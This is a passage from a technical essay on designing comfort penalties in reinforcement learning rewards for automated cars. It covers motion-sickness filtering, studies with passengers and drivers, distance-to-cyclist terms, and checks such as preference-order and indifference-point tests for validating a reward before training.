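| Peak jerk | 1.26 m/s³ | 12.6 m/s³ |
| Squared jerk, total | 47 | 4,737 |
| Squared acceleration after the sickness filter, total | 18.1 | 0.46 |

Both acceleration penalties are the same for the two rides. Peak jerk is peak acceleration multiplied by 2π times the frequency, so a jerk penalty is much lower for the slow sway, even though the slow sway is more likely to cause nausea. The jerk threshold of 5 m/s³ in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* has the same effect, since the fast sway exceeds it on most steps and the slow one never does. With the sickness filter, the penalty for the slow sway is 39 times that for the fast one. Passengers may also dislike the fast shaking, but because of the vibration rather than nausea.

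Certosini and colleagues found a similar reversal when they simulated a whole trip. They optimised a car's speed along 120 km of Italian motorway, including a winding mountain crossing, and used a model of sensory conflict to predict the highest percentage of people who would vomit. Each optimisation minimised travel time plus one penalty. Where they tested a penalty at several weights, the table shows the full range for jerk and the run closest to 71 or 72 minutes for the others.

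| Further penalty | Predicted vomiting | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 58 min |
| Longitudinal jerk | 38.6 to 43.7% | 67 to 68 min |
| Squared acceleration, unfiltered | 21.3% | 71 min |
| Sensory conflict at that moment | 21.0% | 72 min |
| Sensory conflict multiplied by sickness so far | 18.3% | 72 min |

The jerk penalty made the trip slower and the predicted sickness worse. Slowing down for a bend requires jerk, so the penalty probably led the car to hold a steadier speed and take the bends too fast. The unfiltered acceleration penalty did about as well as a penalty on the conflict itself. Penalising acceleration, rather than jerk alone, is therefore a reasonable first step against sickness for a designer who wants to keep the reward simple.

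### Rajesh's comparison of two planners

Rajesh tested whether a reinforcement learning planner could do better by targeting the sickening frequencies. A later article by Rajesh, Zheng and Shyrokau (2023), *Comfort-Oriented Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same experiment. Both planners used a reward of this form, where T is the travel time, W its weight and D the discomfort:

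R = −(W·T + D), with D = ∫ (a_x² + a_y²) dt

The first planner used the unfiltered longitudinal and lateral accelerations, a_x and a_y. The second filtered them, keeping mainly 0.15 to 0.25 Hz in a_x and 0.02 to 0.25 Hz in a_y. Filtering makes D smaller, so the second planner would have driven faster with the same weight on time. Rajesh set W to 0.6 for the first planner and 1 for the second to keep the travel times similar.

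The training roads were 100 m long with one turn and no other traffic. Given the shape of the road and the car's starting speed and position, the planner chose a speed and a lateral position at five points. Smooth curves joined these into a complete drive. Speeds could range from 18 to 50 km/h, and the car could move up to half a metre from the centre of its lane.

Over 10,000 random roads, the filtered discomfort D averaged 19.61 for the first planner and 17.73 for the second, a reduction of 9.6%. Average travel times were almost equal, at 9.78 and 9.87 seconds.

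The 9.6% is a fall in D, a score calculated by a model. Nobody rode in the simulated cars, so there were no reports of nausea to compare. D corresponds to the square of a dose, so the dose itself fell by only about 5%. The second planner had also trained on the score that Rajesh used for the comparison, while the first had trained on a different one. The result therefore shows that reinforcement learning can shift acceleration away from chosen frequencies, which was the aim, but not that passengers would feel better.

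In the turn that Rajesh examined closely, the second planner reduced slow lateral acceleration by braking harder before the bend and accelerating harder after it. Its speed ranged from 6.4 to 11.5 m/s, compared with 7.0 to 9.7 m/s for the first planner. Part of its advantage came from the filters, which count longitudinal acceleration over a much narrower frequency band than lateral acceleration. If the same weighting curve suits every direction, as Bos and colleagues found, replacing lateral acceleration with longitudinal acceleration may help less than the score implies. Peak lateral acceleration was about 3.5 m/s² with both planners, well into the range that participants in the Delft comfort experiment called terrible.

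Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that targeting motion sickness might make the ride less comfortable overall. *Mitigating Motion Sickness with Optimization-based Motion Planning* (2023) found in another simulation that planning with the frequency filter reduced filtered acceleration by up to 11.3% compared with planning without it, but made overall acceleration comfort worse.

Rajesh then compared the filtered planner with human drivers on two roundabouts in the Netherlands. Six volunteers drove a Hyundai Tucson through both in the evening, when traffic was light, and were told to drive smoothly and swiftly. Each made two attempts, and the researchers kept the one that other traffic disturbed less. New versions of the planner, trained with W between 4 and 16, drove the same two stretches of 134 m in a detailed vehicle simulator.

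| | First roundabout | Second roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| Human travel times | 16.8 to 26.6 s | 13.1 to 16.6 s |
| Human filtered discomfort D | 74.3 to 118.1 | 54.4 to 96.3 |
| Planner's D above that of a slower numerical optimiser | 10.9 to 12.9% | 6.2 to 14.2% |

On the first roundabout, the learned planner matched or beat every driver except the best, who did 11.3% better. On the second, three of the six drivers had lower discomfort than even the numerical optimiser achieved. Rajesh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smooth curves, which restrict how both planners can move the car. The learned planner was much faster than the optimiser, producing a plan in under 2 milliseconds rather than about 5 seconds. The unfiltered planner did not drive the roundabouts, so these tests do not show whether the filter helped there.

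### Sickness measured in people

Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Trajectory Planning for Mitigated Motion Sickness*, measured motion sickness in people. Their planner used numerical optimisation instead of reinforcement learning and minimised a weighted sum of the motion sickness dose and travel time. Sixteen students and staff at Delft, 15 of them men, rode in a moving simulator along a winding 16.7 km road designed to cause sickness. Each person took the planned drive and a more aggressive reference drive at least a week apart, and half started with the planned drive. They could not see the road, answered quiz questions on a tablet, and rated their symptoms every 30 seconds. A session stopped if a rating reached 6, which means slight nausea.

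All 16 people were less ill after the planned drive than after the reference drive. Their average sickness rating at the end was 65% lower, and one person had to stop early, compared with seven in the reference drive (six according to the article's conclusion). Scores on a questionnaire afterwards were 43% lower, at 37.7 compared with 65.6. The article's conclusion gives this drop as 57%, which is actually the planned drive's score as a share of the reference drive's.

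The planned drive took 45 minutes and the reference drive took 30. The planned drive's average speed was therefore a third lower, which may explain most of the benefit. Driving the whole reference trip at two-thirds of its speed would reduce every acceleration to 44% of its original value and make the trip last 1.5 times as long. Slowing down alone would therefore cut the dose by 46%, compared with the planner's 53% reduction, from 72.7 to 34 m/s^1.5.

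The experiment therefore shows that slower driving with a sickness penalty helps people, but it doesn't show that the frequency weighting contributes. To test the weighting, the researchers would need a third drive that also took 45 minutes but minimised unfiltered acceleration. They would also need a different test vehicle, because the simulator could not fully reproduce motion below 0.2 Hz. It delivered only about half the dose of the simulated car, and much of the missing motion was the slow swaying that the filter targets.

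More recent work with people supports penalising sensory conflict, though not yet for a car's driving style. In *Reducing Discomfort in Driving Simulators*, Kotian, Jain and colleagues (2025) controlled how a simulator platform moved while 20 people watched the same drive. Penalising predicted conflict as well as errors in the motion reduced the average sickness rating from 3 to 1.5, and participants did not rate the ride as significantly less realistic. Participants felt least sick when the platform did not move at all, but they found that the least realistic. The measured ratings closely matched the model's predictions, which is encouraging for designers who want to use such a model in a reward. However, sickness fell because the simulator moved less than the car it imitated, and a real car cannot avoid the motion needed to make a turn.

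### Why the penalty needs a memory

A driving reward typically arrives every 0.1 s, one-fiftieth of a swing at 0.2 Hz. A single reading of 1 m/s² could come from either of the two oscillations above, so telling them apart requires a record of recent motion, which the filter holds. In Rajesh's lateral filter, the influence of past acceleration takes about eight seconds to fall to a third of its initial value.

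The policy also has to observe the filter's stored values. Otherwise the same action in what looks like the same situation earns different penalties, and the policy's inputs don't account for the difference. The stored values add little to the input, as Rajesh's type of filter stores only two numbers per direction. Rajesh avoided the problem by having the planner choose a whole drive at once. The reward still had to include 30 seconds after the drive ended, because the filter continued to respond to the last bend.

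Motion sickness builds up over many minutes. Summing the squared filtered acceleration accounts for this only partly, because the same sway adds as much penalty in the first minute, when the passenger feels well, as in the thirtieth. Penalising each increase in the dose would be worse. The dose is the square root of that sum, so the twentieth minute of steady swaying would add only 11% as much penalty as the first, and the policy would have less reason to drive gently as its passenger grew more ill.

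The most successful penalty in the motorway simulation multiplied the current conflict by the sickness already accumulated. It let the car drive fast at first and slow down in bends once sickness had built up. It needed 70 minutes to reach a predicted vomiting rate of about 20%, while the unfiltered acceleration penalty needed 75.

*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its planner a similar memory. The planner updates a predicted MISC rating every 0.25 s, looks ten seconds ahead, and applies a penalty that rises steeply as the rating approaches 1. The tests simulated passengers with formulas that converted speed, acceleration and predicted sickness into an emotion score. This score improved in seven of nine scenarios, but the improvement has not yet been confirmed with real passengers.

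The slow build-up of sickness also complicates reinforcement learning. With a discount factor of 0.99 per 0.1 s, a penalty for nausea ten minutes ahead has almost no effect on how the policy takes the current bend. The designer should therefore penalise the motion when it happens rather than when the passenger becomes ill. Another problem is that short training drives end before sickness accumulates. Starting each one at a random level of sickness would train the policy on queasy passengers without simulating the previous half hour.

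### Susceptible passengers and screens

People differ so much in susceptibility that no single weight suits everyone. Mo and colleagues use a model with two numbers for each passenger, one for sensitivity and one for how quickly sickness changes. The sensitivity value for their highly susceptible passenger is more than four times that of the least susceptible. They assume the car already has both numbers, which would be hard to obtain for a new taxi passenger. A questionnaire may not be enough, because in the experiment by Jain and colleagues, answers about past motion sickness did not correlate significantly with how ill people became.

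The samples are also atypical. Kotian and colleagues report an average susceptibility score of 49.6 for their participants, compared with 12.9 in the general population. A weight that protects such people would make many others travel slowly for little benefit. Certosini and colleagues suggest letting passengers adjust the weight themselves. In the doctoral dissertation *Towards Sickness-free Automated Driving* (2025), Jain likewise proposes planners that adapt to individual preferences or the passenger's physical state.

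Motion sickness also depends on what the passenger is looking at. Reading or watching a screen adds to the sensory conflict, and automated cars will encourage both. Neither an acceleration penalty nor the dose value accounts for this, because both are calculated only from the vehicle's motion.

Mo and colleagues' model takes into account whether the passenger is looking inside the car, looking outside or sitting with closed eyes. A real car would need a camera or another sensor to detect this, and the policy would have to receive that information during training. For winding stretches, Jain and colleagues suggest a simpler alternative: asking passengers to put the screen away and watch the road.

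## Discomfort that motion sensors do not record

Motion sickness starts with motion, but passengers also dislike things they only see or expect, and an accelerometer may read zero throughout. For example, a car travelling 10 m behind a lorry on a straight road, with both at a steady 25 m/s, has no acceleration, jerk or yaw rate, but its passengers may dislike being only 0.4 seconds behind the lorry.

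Interviews that Peng and colleagues held in 2023 and published in 2026 suggest what passengers notice. The 27 participants had just ridden 7 km around Delft in a van presented as self-driving but driven by a person hidden behind a partition. Sixteen talked about the distance to other road users, and ten about accelerating or braking. These counts don't measure importance, and passengers had little reason to complain about closeness because the drivers had instructions to keep large gaps and brake gently.

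Passengers complained about timing. One would have braked earlier once or twice. Some found the van slow to react to traffic lights, like a distracted human driver, and some were confused when it gave way to pedestrians who had no right of way. A car that hesitates for two seconds at a green light is not accelerating, so an acceleration penalty misses the delay. A time penalty counts the delay, but treats it the same as two more seconds at a red light.

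### What the experts included in comfort

Peng and colleagues held a workshop in 2021, reported in 2024, in which nine specialists listed what makes people comfortable or uncomfortable in taxis, buses and trains, and then did the same for automated cars. Everything they listed for existing vehicles also applied to automated ones. For automated cars, they added sources of comfort such as good communication with the passenger and a car whose abilities match expectations, and sources of discomfort such as threats to privacy and not feeling in control.

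The resulting framework has two layers. The physical layer contains the forces on the body, vibration, temperature, noise and the seat. The psychological layer contains trust, perceived safety, how natural the driving feels, privacy, freedom to do other things, awareness of the situation and whether the car does what the passenger expects. Penalties on acceleration and jerk address the forces and some of the vibration, two of the twelve items. The framework has no weights, so a designer can use it to identify what a reward omits but not to judge how much each omission matters.

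### Comfortable and natural driving in the Leeds simulator

*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022) compared three driving styles in a simulator experiment at the University of Leeds. The same experiment supplied the ratings for the 2025 regression on lateral acceleration and yaw rate. The defensive style was a recording of a driver who scored low on a thrill-seeking questionnaire, and the aggressive style was a recording of a high scorer. A neural network trained on ten other people's driving produced the third style.

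Participants rated each section of the road for comfort and, on a different day, for naturalness, which the researchers defined as closeness to the participant's own driving. For each pair of styles, the table shows the odds of a higher rating for the first style divided by the odds for the second.

| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive against neural network | 7.2 | 5.0 |
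| Defensive against aggressive | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Aggressive against neural network | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The aggressive style was therefore much closer to the defensive one in naturalness than in comfort. Driving can feel familiar and still be unpleasant.

The network's low scores don't prove that people dislike mechanical driving, because a better controller might have felt just as mechanical and scored higher. The network planned only one second ahead, or 27 m at the 60 mph limit, and changed speed often. The researchers had little data to train it on and tuned the car's controls by hand.

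In the regression by Peng and colleagues, eight measurements explained 11% of the variation in comfort and 10% of the variation in naturalness. Seven of them describe the car's speed and motion. The eighth, the car's distance from the centre of the road, was the only measure of closeness, and it had no detectable effect. The estimated drop in comfort for an increase of one standard deviation was 0.07 points, compared with 0.93 for lateral acceleration.

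This is very weak evidence that closeness doesn't matter. The three styles kept nearly the same position on the road, so passengers had little difference to react to. The route had parked cars and hedges, but the car never had to deal with other traffic, cyclists or pedestrians.

### Two ways to pass a cyclist

Suppose a car travelling at 14 m/s comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 m/s near the kerb. In the close pass, the car keeps its speed and line and passes half a metre from the cyclist. In the wide pass, it brakes to 10 m/s, moves out by a metre over three seconds, stays there for two seconds, moves back over three seconds and returns to 14 m/s. It brakes and speeds up at 1 m/s².

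| | Close pass | Wide pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the cyclist | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Speed while passing | 14 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Peak acceleration | 0 | 1.0 m/s² |
| Absolute acceleration, total | 0 | 10.7 |
| Squared acceleration, total | 0 | 9.5 |
| Absolute yaw rate, total | 0 | 0.27 |
| Time lost | 0 | 3.4 s |

Most passengers would presumably choose the wide pass. Nobody seems to have asked people to compare these exact drives, but keeping enough distance from cars, cyclists and pedestrians was the main thing the interviewees in Delft wanted from the van's behaviour around other road users.

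Every penalty on acceleration, jerk or yaw rate favours the close pass, unless it has a threshold that neither drive reaches. In that case the penalty is the same for both drives, and the close pass scores higher because it takes less time.

Increasing the comfort weight makes the error worse. With the weights from the emergency-braking example, 0.2 on squared acceleration and 0.4 on each second, the wide pass scores 3.3 points lower than the close pass. Doubling the comfort weight raises the difference to 5.2 points.

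A collision penalty corrects the ranking only if close passes sometimes end in collisions during training, for example because simulated cyclists wobble or swerve. If the cyclists always ride in a straight line, the policy can pass them at half a metre without ever hitting one. With a penalty of 100, the wide pass scores higher once it reduces the chance of a collision by 3.3 percentage points. With the penalty of 1,960 that makes a policy brake hard at a 1% risk, a reduction of 0.17 points is enough. Realistic cyclists and a large collision penalty would therefore make the policy leave some of the distance that passengers want, but only as much as safety requires.

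### Writing the missing terms by hand

The most direct remedy is to penalise closeness itself. A simulator knows where everyone is, and a real car can estimate it. Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, fitted a test car with six cameras, five radars and a laser scanner, and used them to calculate its distance from other road users in several ways. A reward needs more than one of these measures:

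- **Sideways gap** is the measure for passing. Time to collision can miss a close pass completely, because the two paths never meet.
- **Time headway**, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, is the measure for following. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, however short the gap.
- **Time to collision** is the measure for approaching. It falls while the car is still cruising towards a queue, so it can register late braking before the brakes come on.

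The penalty's formula matters as much here as it does for acceleration. Suppose the reward subtracts a fixed amount for every second the car spends less than 1.5 m from a cyclist. They are side by side while the car gains about 6 m on the bicycle. If the bicycle is moving at 5 m/s, this takes 1.2 seconds when the car is driving at 10 m/s and 0.67 seconds at 14 m/s. The car therefore loses less reward by passing faster.

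Multiplying by the square of the speed difference u removes the fault. If s is the number of metres by which the gap falls short of 1.5 m, and w_g is the weight, a penalty of w_g · s² · u² per second adds up to

total = 6 · w_g · s² · u

The penalty is 54w_g for the close pass, 30w_g for the same half-metre gap at 10 m/s, and zero for the wide pass. The wide pass scores higher than the close pass if w_g is above about 0.06.

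A less obvious fault of time to collision is that it can penalise a very gentle stop for ending close to the next bumper. If a car brakes at a constant rate b and stops g metres behind a queue, its lowest time to collision is √(2g/b), from any ordinary starting speed. Braking at 1 m/s² and stopping 3 m short gives 2.4 seconds, but stopping 1 m short gives 1.4 seconds, which the car reaches at walking pace. A penalty on anything below two seconds would therefore apply to the second stop, even though the braking is just as gentle. The designer could switch the term off at low speed, but would then have another threshold to tune.

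Predictability is the hardest of these qualities to put into a formula. A reward could penalise the difference between the car's current plan and its plan a second earlier. This would discourage the frequent changes of speed in the Leeds network's driving, but it would also penalise a prompt reaction to a child stepping into the road.

A penalty on acceleration and yaw rate also cannot account for what the passenger understands about the situation. Peng and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Carlowitz and colleagues in which passengers generally preferred gentler braking but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly.

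### Fitting a comfort model to people's judgements

A designer can estimate the weights from passengers' judgements instead of guessing them. The first step is to collect ratings during a ride. Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat compared two methods, pressing a yes or no button and rating on an 11-point scale. Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring passengers’ comfort and perceived safety in automated driving* that the literature rarely discusses best practice for such measurements.

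Devriendt and colleagues had 23 passengers turn a hand-held dial to show their comfort from moment to moment, while sensors recorded heartbeat, skin conductance and eye movements. An expert drove them around a test track defensively, normally and aggressively, then repeated all three styles from behind a screen.

In one example, as the car slowed behind another, the time to collision dipped, the passenger's comfort score fell, and skin conductance rose shortly afterwards. During overtaking, passengers tended to report more stress when the time to collision was shorter and the top speed was higher. Responses varied widely, and Devriendt and colleagues had not yet fitted a model or tested these patterns statistically. Skin conductance also needs interpretation, because it rises with excitement as well as fear.

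Passengers can also choose between pairs of drives. A common model gives the probability that someone prefers drive A to drive B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(C_A − C_B))

where C_A and C_B are comfort scores calculated from measurements of each drive. Fitting means finding the weights in C that make the observed choices most probable. If A's score is 1.1 higher, the model predicts that three people in four will choose A. Choices avoid the problem that some people give higher ratings than others for everything. In the Leeds simulator, these personal differences had a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the 11-point scale, more than the effect of one standard deviation of lateral acceleration.

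The 2025 regression by Peng and colleagues is a comfort model of this general kind, fitted to about 1,650 ratings. Those ratings cover only 69 different pieces of driving (three styles on each of 23 sections), so the data contain much more information about the passengers than about the effects of motion. Adding the rater's identity and the driving style to the model raises the explained variation from 11% to 47%.

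A reward has neither piece of information, because the passenger is unknown and the policy in training drives in a new style, so the 11% is the relevant figure. Suppose one passenger rates two sections driven in two unfamiliar styles. If everything follows a bell curve, the published variances imply that the eight measurements would identify the higher-rated section about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

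Even that may be optimistic, because it describes the ratings used for fitting. A proper validation leaves out whole passengers, whole roads and whole driving styles. Leaving out ratings at random is too easy a test, because other passengers' ratings of the same piece of driving remain in the data. With only three styles, leaving one out means fitting on just two.

The last step is to use the Leeds model as a reward. It gives one score per section of about 40 seconds, calculated from the highest value of each measurement, so the policy would have to observe the peaks so far and receive its reward at the end of the section. Training would then favour any behaviour that the model scores too highly. Raising peak longitudinal jerk by one standard deviation adds 0.34 points to predicted comfort, while the same increase in peak longitudinal acceleration subtracts only 0.08. One sharp tap on the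 brakes in each section could therefore raise the score by about a quarter of a point.

A fitted model is still a proxy, because it predicts people's past judgements from a chosen set of measurements. The Leeds model has no input for a cyclist, so it would score the two passes from the car's own motion and position on the road. Adding the gap to the cyclist as an input would help only if some passengers had experienced and rated close passes. The model also depends on the question that people answered. The Leeds participants rated whether the driving caused "any feeling of uneasiness or discomfort", so their answers provide little information about what makes a ride pleasant.

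Ratings are probably most useful for setting the weights of a few hand-written terms that the designer has already fixed as penalties or bonuses. If the jerk term can't become a bonus, tapping the brakes no longer raises the reward. The reward then fits the collected ratings somewhat less accurately but is harder to exploit.

### Whether people want to be driven as they drive

If passengers wanted a car to drive as they do, designers could learn the reward from recordings of each person's driving. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with 15 students. Each student drove a simulated 9.6-mile route and returned later to ride as a passenger in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students did not know that one of the styles was their own.

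The students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to prefer the style they believed was most like theirs, but this belief had little relation to how similar the styles actually were. A reward learned from their recorded driving would therefore have produced a car more aggressive than they wanted. Asking them to describe their own driving would have indicated their preferences fairly well, but would have been misleading about how they drove.

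This result is especially relevant to motion penalties because nobody felt any acceleration. The equipment was a classroom projection screen and a table with a steering wheel and pedals. Basu and colleagues scored defensiveness using distances to other cars, time headways, braking distances and speeds at junctions. The students chose between driving styles by what they saw, and they still wanted a gentler one. But 12 of the 15 students were under 25, and people who feel the motion may judge driving styles differently.

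The Leeds experiments partly confirm this. Among the 11 participants who scored higher for thrill-seeking, the difference in naturalness between the aggressive and defensive styles was too small to rule out chance. But the odds of a higher comfort rating were 4.5 times as great for the defensive style in this group, and 3.9 times as great among the other 13 participants. Peng and colleagues see this as a reason to personalise automated driving. For comfort alone, the similar figures suggest that a defensive default would suit both groups.

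Peng and colleagues (2025) also compared the automated driving with each participant's own manual driving on the same road. Comfort was 0.46 points higher when the car's speed was one standard deviation closer to the participant's own, but a closer match in lateral jerk lowered comfort by 0.56 points. All the similarity measures together explained only 4% of the variation in comfort.

The result for speed can be consistent with the students' preference for more defensive driving, because the measure does not distinguish between a car that is too fast and one that is too slow. A passenger who would like to travel slightly slower than they drive would still prefer a car that closely matched their own speed over one that went much faster.

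Age may matter too. In a 2018 study by Hartwich and colleagues, summarised by Peng and colleagues, drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred one faster than their own. Assuming that every passenger wants a more cautious version of their own driving would therefore be wrong for some older people. Preferences also change with the trip. Two of the interviewees in Delft said they would want a relaxed drive on holiday but a faster one when late for an appointment.

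*Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving* recommends selectable driving styles, systems that adapt to discomfort as it occurs, or both. Selectable styles are easier to build, because a designer can train one policy that takes the passenger's priorities as an input, as Surmann and colleagues did. The settings should describe features of the ride, such as the pace and the distance to the car ahead, because people are poor judges of their own driving. Passengers should not be able to set the minimum gap to a cyclist, because the cyclist has no say in the choice.

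## Checking the proxy on recorded drives before training

Designers can find many of these faults without training a policy. A reward is a formula, so a computer can calculate the return of any recorded or invented drive almost instantly, and the designer can check whether better drives score higher. The easiest checks need only the formula, others need a few invented drives, and the hardest need passengers' ratings.

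In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. The closest they found was a list of manual checks by Knox and colleagues.

### Eight checks on the formula

The list has eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning. The right-hand column applies each check to comfort.

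| Check | What a failure looks like in a comfort penalty |
|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward penalises a way of driving, such as changing lanes, and not what the passenger feels |
| Wrong preference order | A drive that people clearly like less scores higher |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Risking a crash or a violent stop scores higher than a safe choice that people would prefer |
| Learnable loophole | The policy can raise its score with odd behaviour, such as tapping the brakes |
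| Missing attribute | No term covers nausea or the distance to a cyclist |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same thing, like the two longitudinal jerk terms in Surmann and colleagues' comfort reward |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the weights by watching trained policies |
| Incomplete description | The designer has not stated the time step, the discount factor or how the reward treats the end of a drive |

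Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Thirteen of the rewards included terms that shaped behaviour, and two more arguably did. Of the ten papers they examined in detail, eight had such terms, and none of those eight explained which part of the reward was the true goal and which was there to help learning. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a drive.

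A designer should also check the evidence behind each term. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* justifies its jerk penalty by citing de Winkel and colleagues for a strong linear correlation between jerk and perceived ride quality. But in that experiment the strong linear relationship was with acceleration, and participants on average found pushes with higher jerk slightly less uncomfortable.

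### The preference-order test

People find it hard to give a drive a consistent score, but they can often say which of two drives is better. The preference-order test compares their choice with the reward. If G is the return and A ≺ B means that people like drive A less than drive B, the reward should satisfy

A ≺ B if and only if G(A) < G(B)

One pair of drives that breaks this rule is enough to show a fault, but not how serious it is. The fault is probably serious if people strongly prefer the drive with the lower score.

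Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that stays parked. They assumed that everyone would rather stay parked. They had enough information to make the comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

The reward published with the CARLA simulator in 2017 is one of the seven. It gives one point per metre travelled and subtracts only 0.00002 for total collision damage and 2 for leaving the lane completely. On a one-kilometre route, a complete drive scores 1,003, the crash scores 501 and the parked car scores 0. The reward therefore ranks arriving safely highest, but it also ranks driving to a certain crash above staying parked.

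### Five pairs for a comfort penalty

The same test works for comfort if the designer picks pairs on which nearly everyone would agree. The following five pairs use manoeuvres from earlier sections, with the sway and vibration adjusted to make people's preference clearer.

| Pair | Drive people should prefer | Fault exposed by a tie or the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft or hard stop:** from 14 m/s in 98 m, braking at 1 m/s² throughout, or cruising and then braking at 7 m/s² | Soft stop | An exponent of 1 or less, or heavy discounting |
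| **Same yaw rate, two speeds:** turning at 0.2 rad/s for three seconds, at 5 m/s or 20 m/s | Slower turn | Using yaw rate to represent sideways force |
| **Slow sway or brief vibration:** 20 minutes of swaying at 0.2 Hz, or a steady 20-minute ride with one minute of shaking at 2 Hz, both peaking at 1 m/s² | Brief vibration | Too much weight on jerk, and none on nausea |
| **Close or wide pass:** passing a cyclist at 14 m/s with a gap of 0.5 m, or at 10 m/s with a gap of 1.5 m | Wide pass | No term for distance |
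| **Emergency stop or collision:** braking at 7 m/s² for two seconds, or hitting a pedestrian 14 m ahead | Emergency stop | A comfort weight too large for the collision penalty |

The next table shows how four common penalties rank the first four pairs, without discounting. The jerk column assumes that braking and turning forces build up and fall away over one second.

| Pair | Absolute acceleration | Squared acceleration | Absolute yaw rate | Squared jerk |
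|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft or hard stop | Tie | Right | Tie | Right |
| Same yaw rate, two speeds | Right | Right | Tie | Right |
| Slow sway or brief vibration | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Close or wide pass | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Squared acceleration does best, but it ranks the sway and the vibration correctly only because the sway lasts longer. If both lasted 20 minutes, their acceleration penalties would be equal. We would also be less sure which one passengers would find worse, since 20 minutes of shaking is unpleasant too. Ranking them would then require passengers' ratings and probably a motion-sickness filter.

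The emergency pair tests the whole reward, because any acceleration penalty by itself favours not braking. With the weights used earlier, a reward with a collision penalty of 10 fails this test. A designer should also score the other pairs with the whole reward, since a time bonus can reverse a ranking that the comfort term gets right.

The designer can run this check without a simulator. Each drive can be a list of speeds, headings and distances at the time step planned for training, but the designer should score it with the actual training code and discount factor. The scores may reveal a wrong sign or unit that nobody noticed in the formula.

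People's preferences can depend on details that the pair leaves out. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) compared a ranked set of driving rules with human choices between trajectories. In one scene, where several pedestrians walked close to the car, the rules favoured moving away, but most people preferred the car to hold its course rather than manoeuvre abruptly. A designer should therefore specify who moved close to whom and how sharply the car moves aside, and show the pair to a few people if it isn't obvious which option they would prefer.

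### The indifference-point test

Ranking single drives correctly is not enough, because training maximises the average return. If a policy usually drives well but sometimes crashes, its average depends on how much lower a crash scores than a good drive.

The indifference-point test measures this. It needs a bad drive A, a middling drive B and a good drive C. The indifference point is the probability p at which the certain drive B has the same return as a gamble between the other two:

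G(B) = p · G(C) + (1 − p) · G(A)

which gives

p = (G(B) − G(A)) / (G(C) − G(A))

Knox and colleagues used a crash for A, staying parked for B and a successful drive for C. They applied the test to the two rewards that had ranked the crash below staying parked. For LeTS-Drive, a successful 40 m drive scores about −31, staying parked until time runs out scores −120, and a crash halfway scores about −2,342. (They report −515.71 for the crash, which omits the speed-dependent part of the penalty, but their value of p includes it.) This gives p = 0.962, so driving scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes once for every 25 successful drives, or about once a kilometre.

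LeTS-Drive had the strictest reward of the nine, but Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 and still be acceptable under it.

For comfort, the bad outcome can be a violent stop instead of a crash. Let C be a quick, smooth trip, A the same trip with one stop at 7 m/s², and B a smooth trip that arrives 20 seconds later. With the weights from the emergency example, 0.2 on squared acceleration and 0.4 on each second, B scores 8 points less than C, and A scores 19.6 less, ignoring the time lost in the stop. The indifference point is

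p = (−8 + 19.6) / 19.6 = 0.59

The quicker service therefore scores higher as long as fewer than 41% of its trips include a violent stop. Passengers would probably tolerate far fewer. A designer could ask them how many such stops in a hundred trips they would accept in exchange for arriving 20 seconds sooner on every trip, or offer two services and see which they choose again.

Suppose the answer is one in a hundred. The violent stop should then incur a penalty of 800. Increasing the weight on squared acceleration enough to reach that figure would lower the least-penalised constant braking rate from 1 m/s² to 0.16 m/s², and the car would crawl up to every junction. The problem is the exponent, because raising acceleration to the power of about 4.6 instead of 2, with a weight of 0.056, keeps the least-penalised rate at 1 m/s² and still gives the violent stop a penalty of 800. The collision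 penalty would then have to be far above 800.

### Agreement with ratings over many drives

Invented pairs test only the faults that the designer thought of. Ratings of recorded drives can reveal others. Passengers rate each drive, the designer calculates its penalty, and a rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. The scale of the ratings does not matter. One common version, Kendall's tau, counts pairs of drives:

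tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means complete disagreement, and a formula that ranks at random averages 0. The table uses six manoeuvres from the earlier calculations, and the trips are otherwise identical. The ratings are invented, with 10 as the most comfortable.

| Manoeuvre | Rating | Squared acceleration | Absolute acceleration |
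|---|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 9 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| Turn at 5 m/s | 8 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| Gentle stop | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| Turn at 8 m/s | 4 | 53.6 | 12.6 |
| Close pass | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard stop | 1 | 98 | 14 |

Six drives make 15 pairs. Squared acceleration ranks 11 of them as the passengers did and four the other way, so Kendall's tau is 7/15, or 0.47. All four errors involve the close pass, which has the lowest penalty and the second-lowest rating. Without that drive, the two rankings would agree perfectly. Six drives are too few to prove much, because a random ranking would do at least this well about one time in seven.

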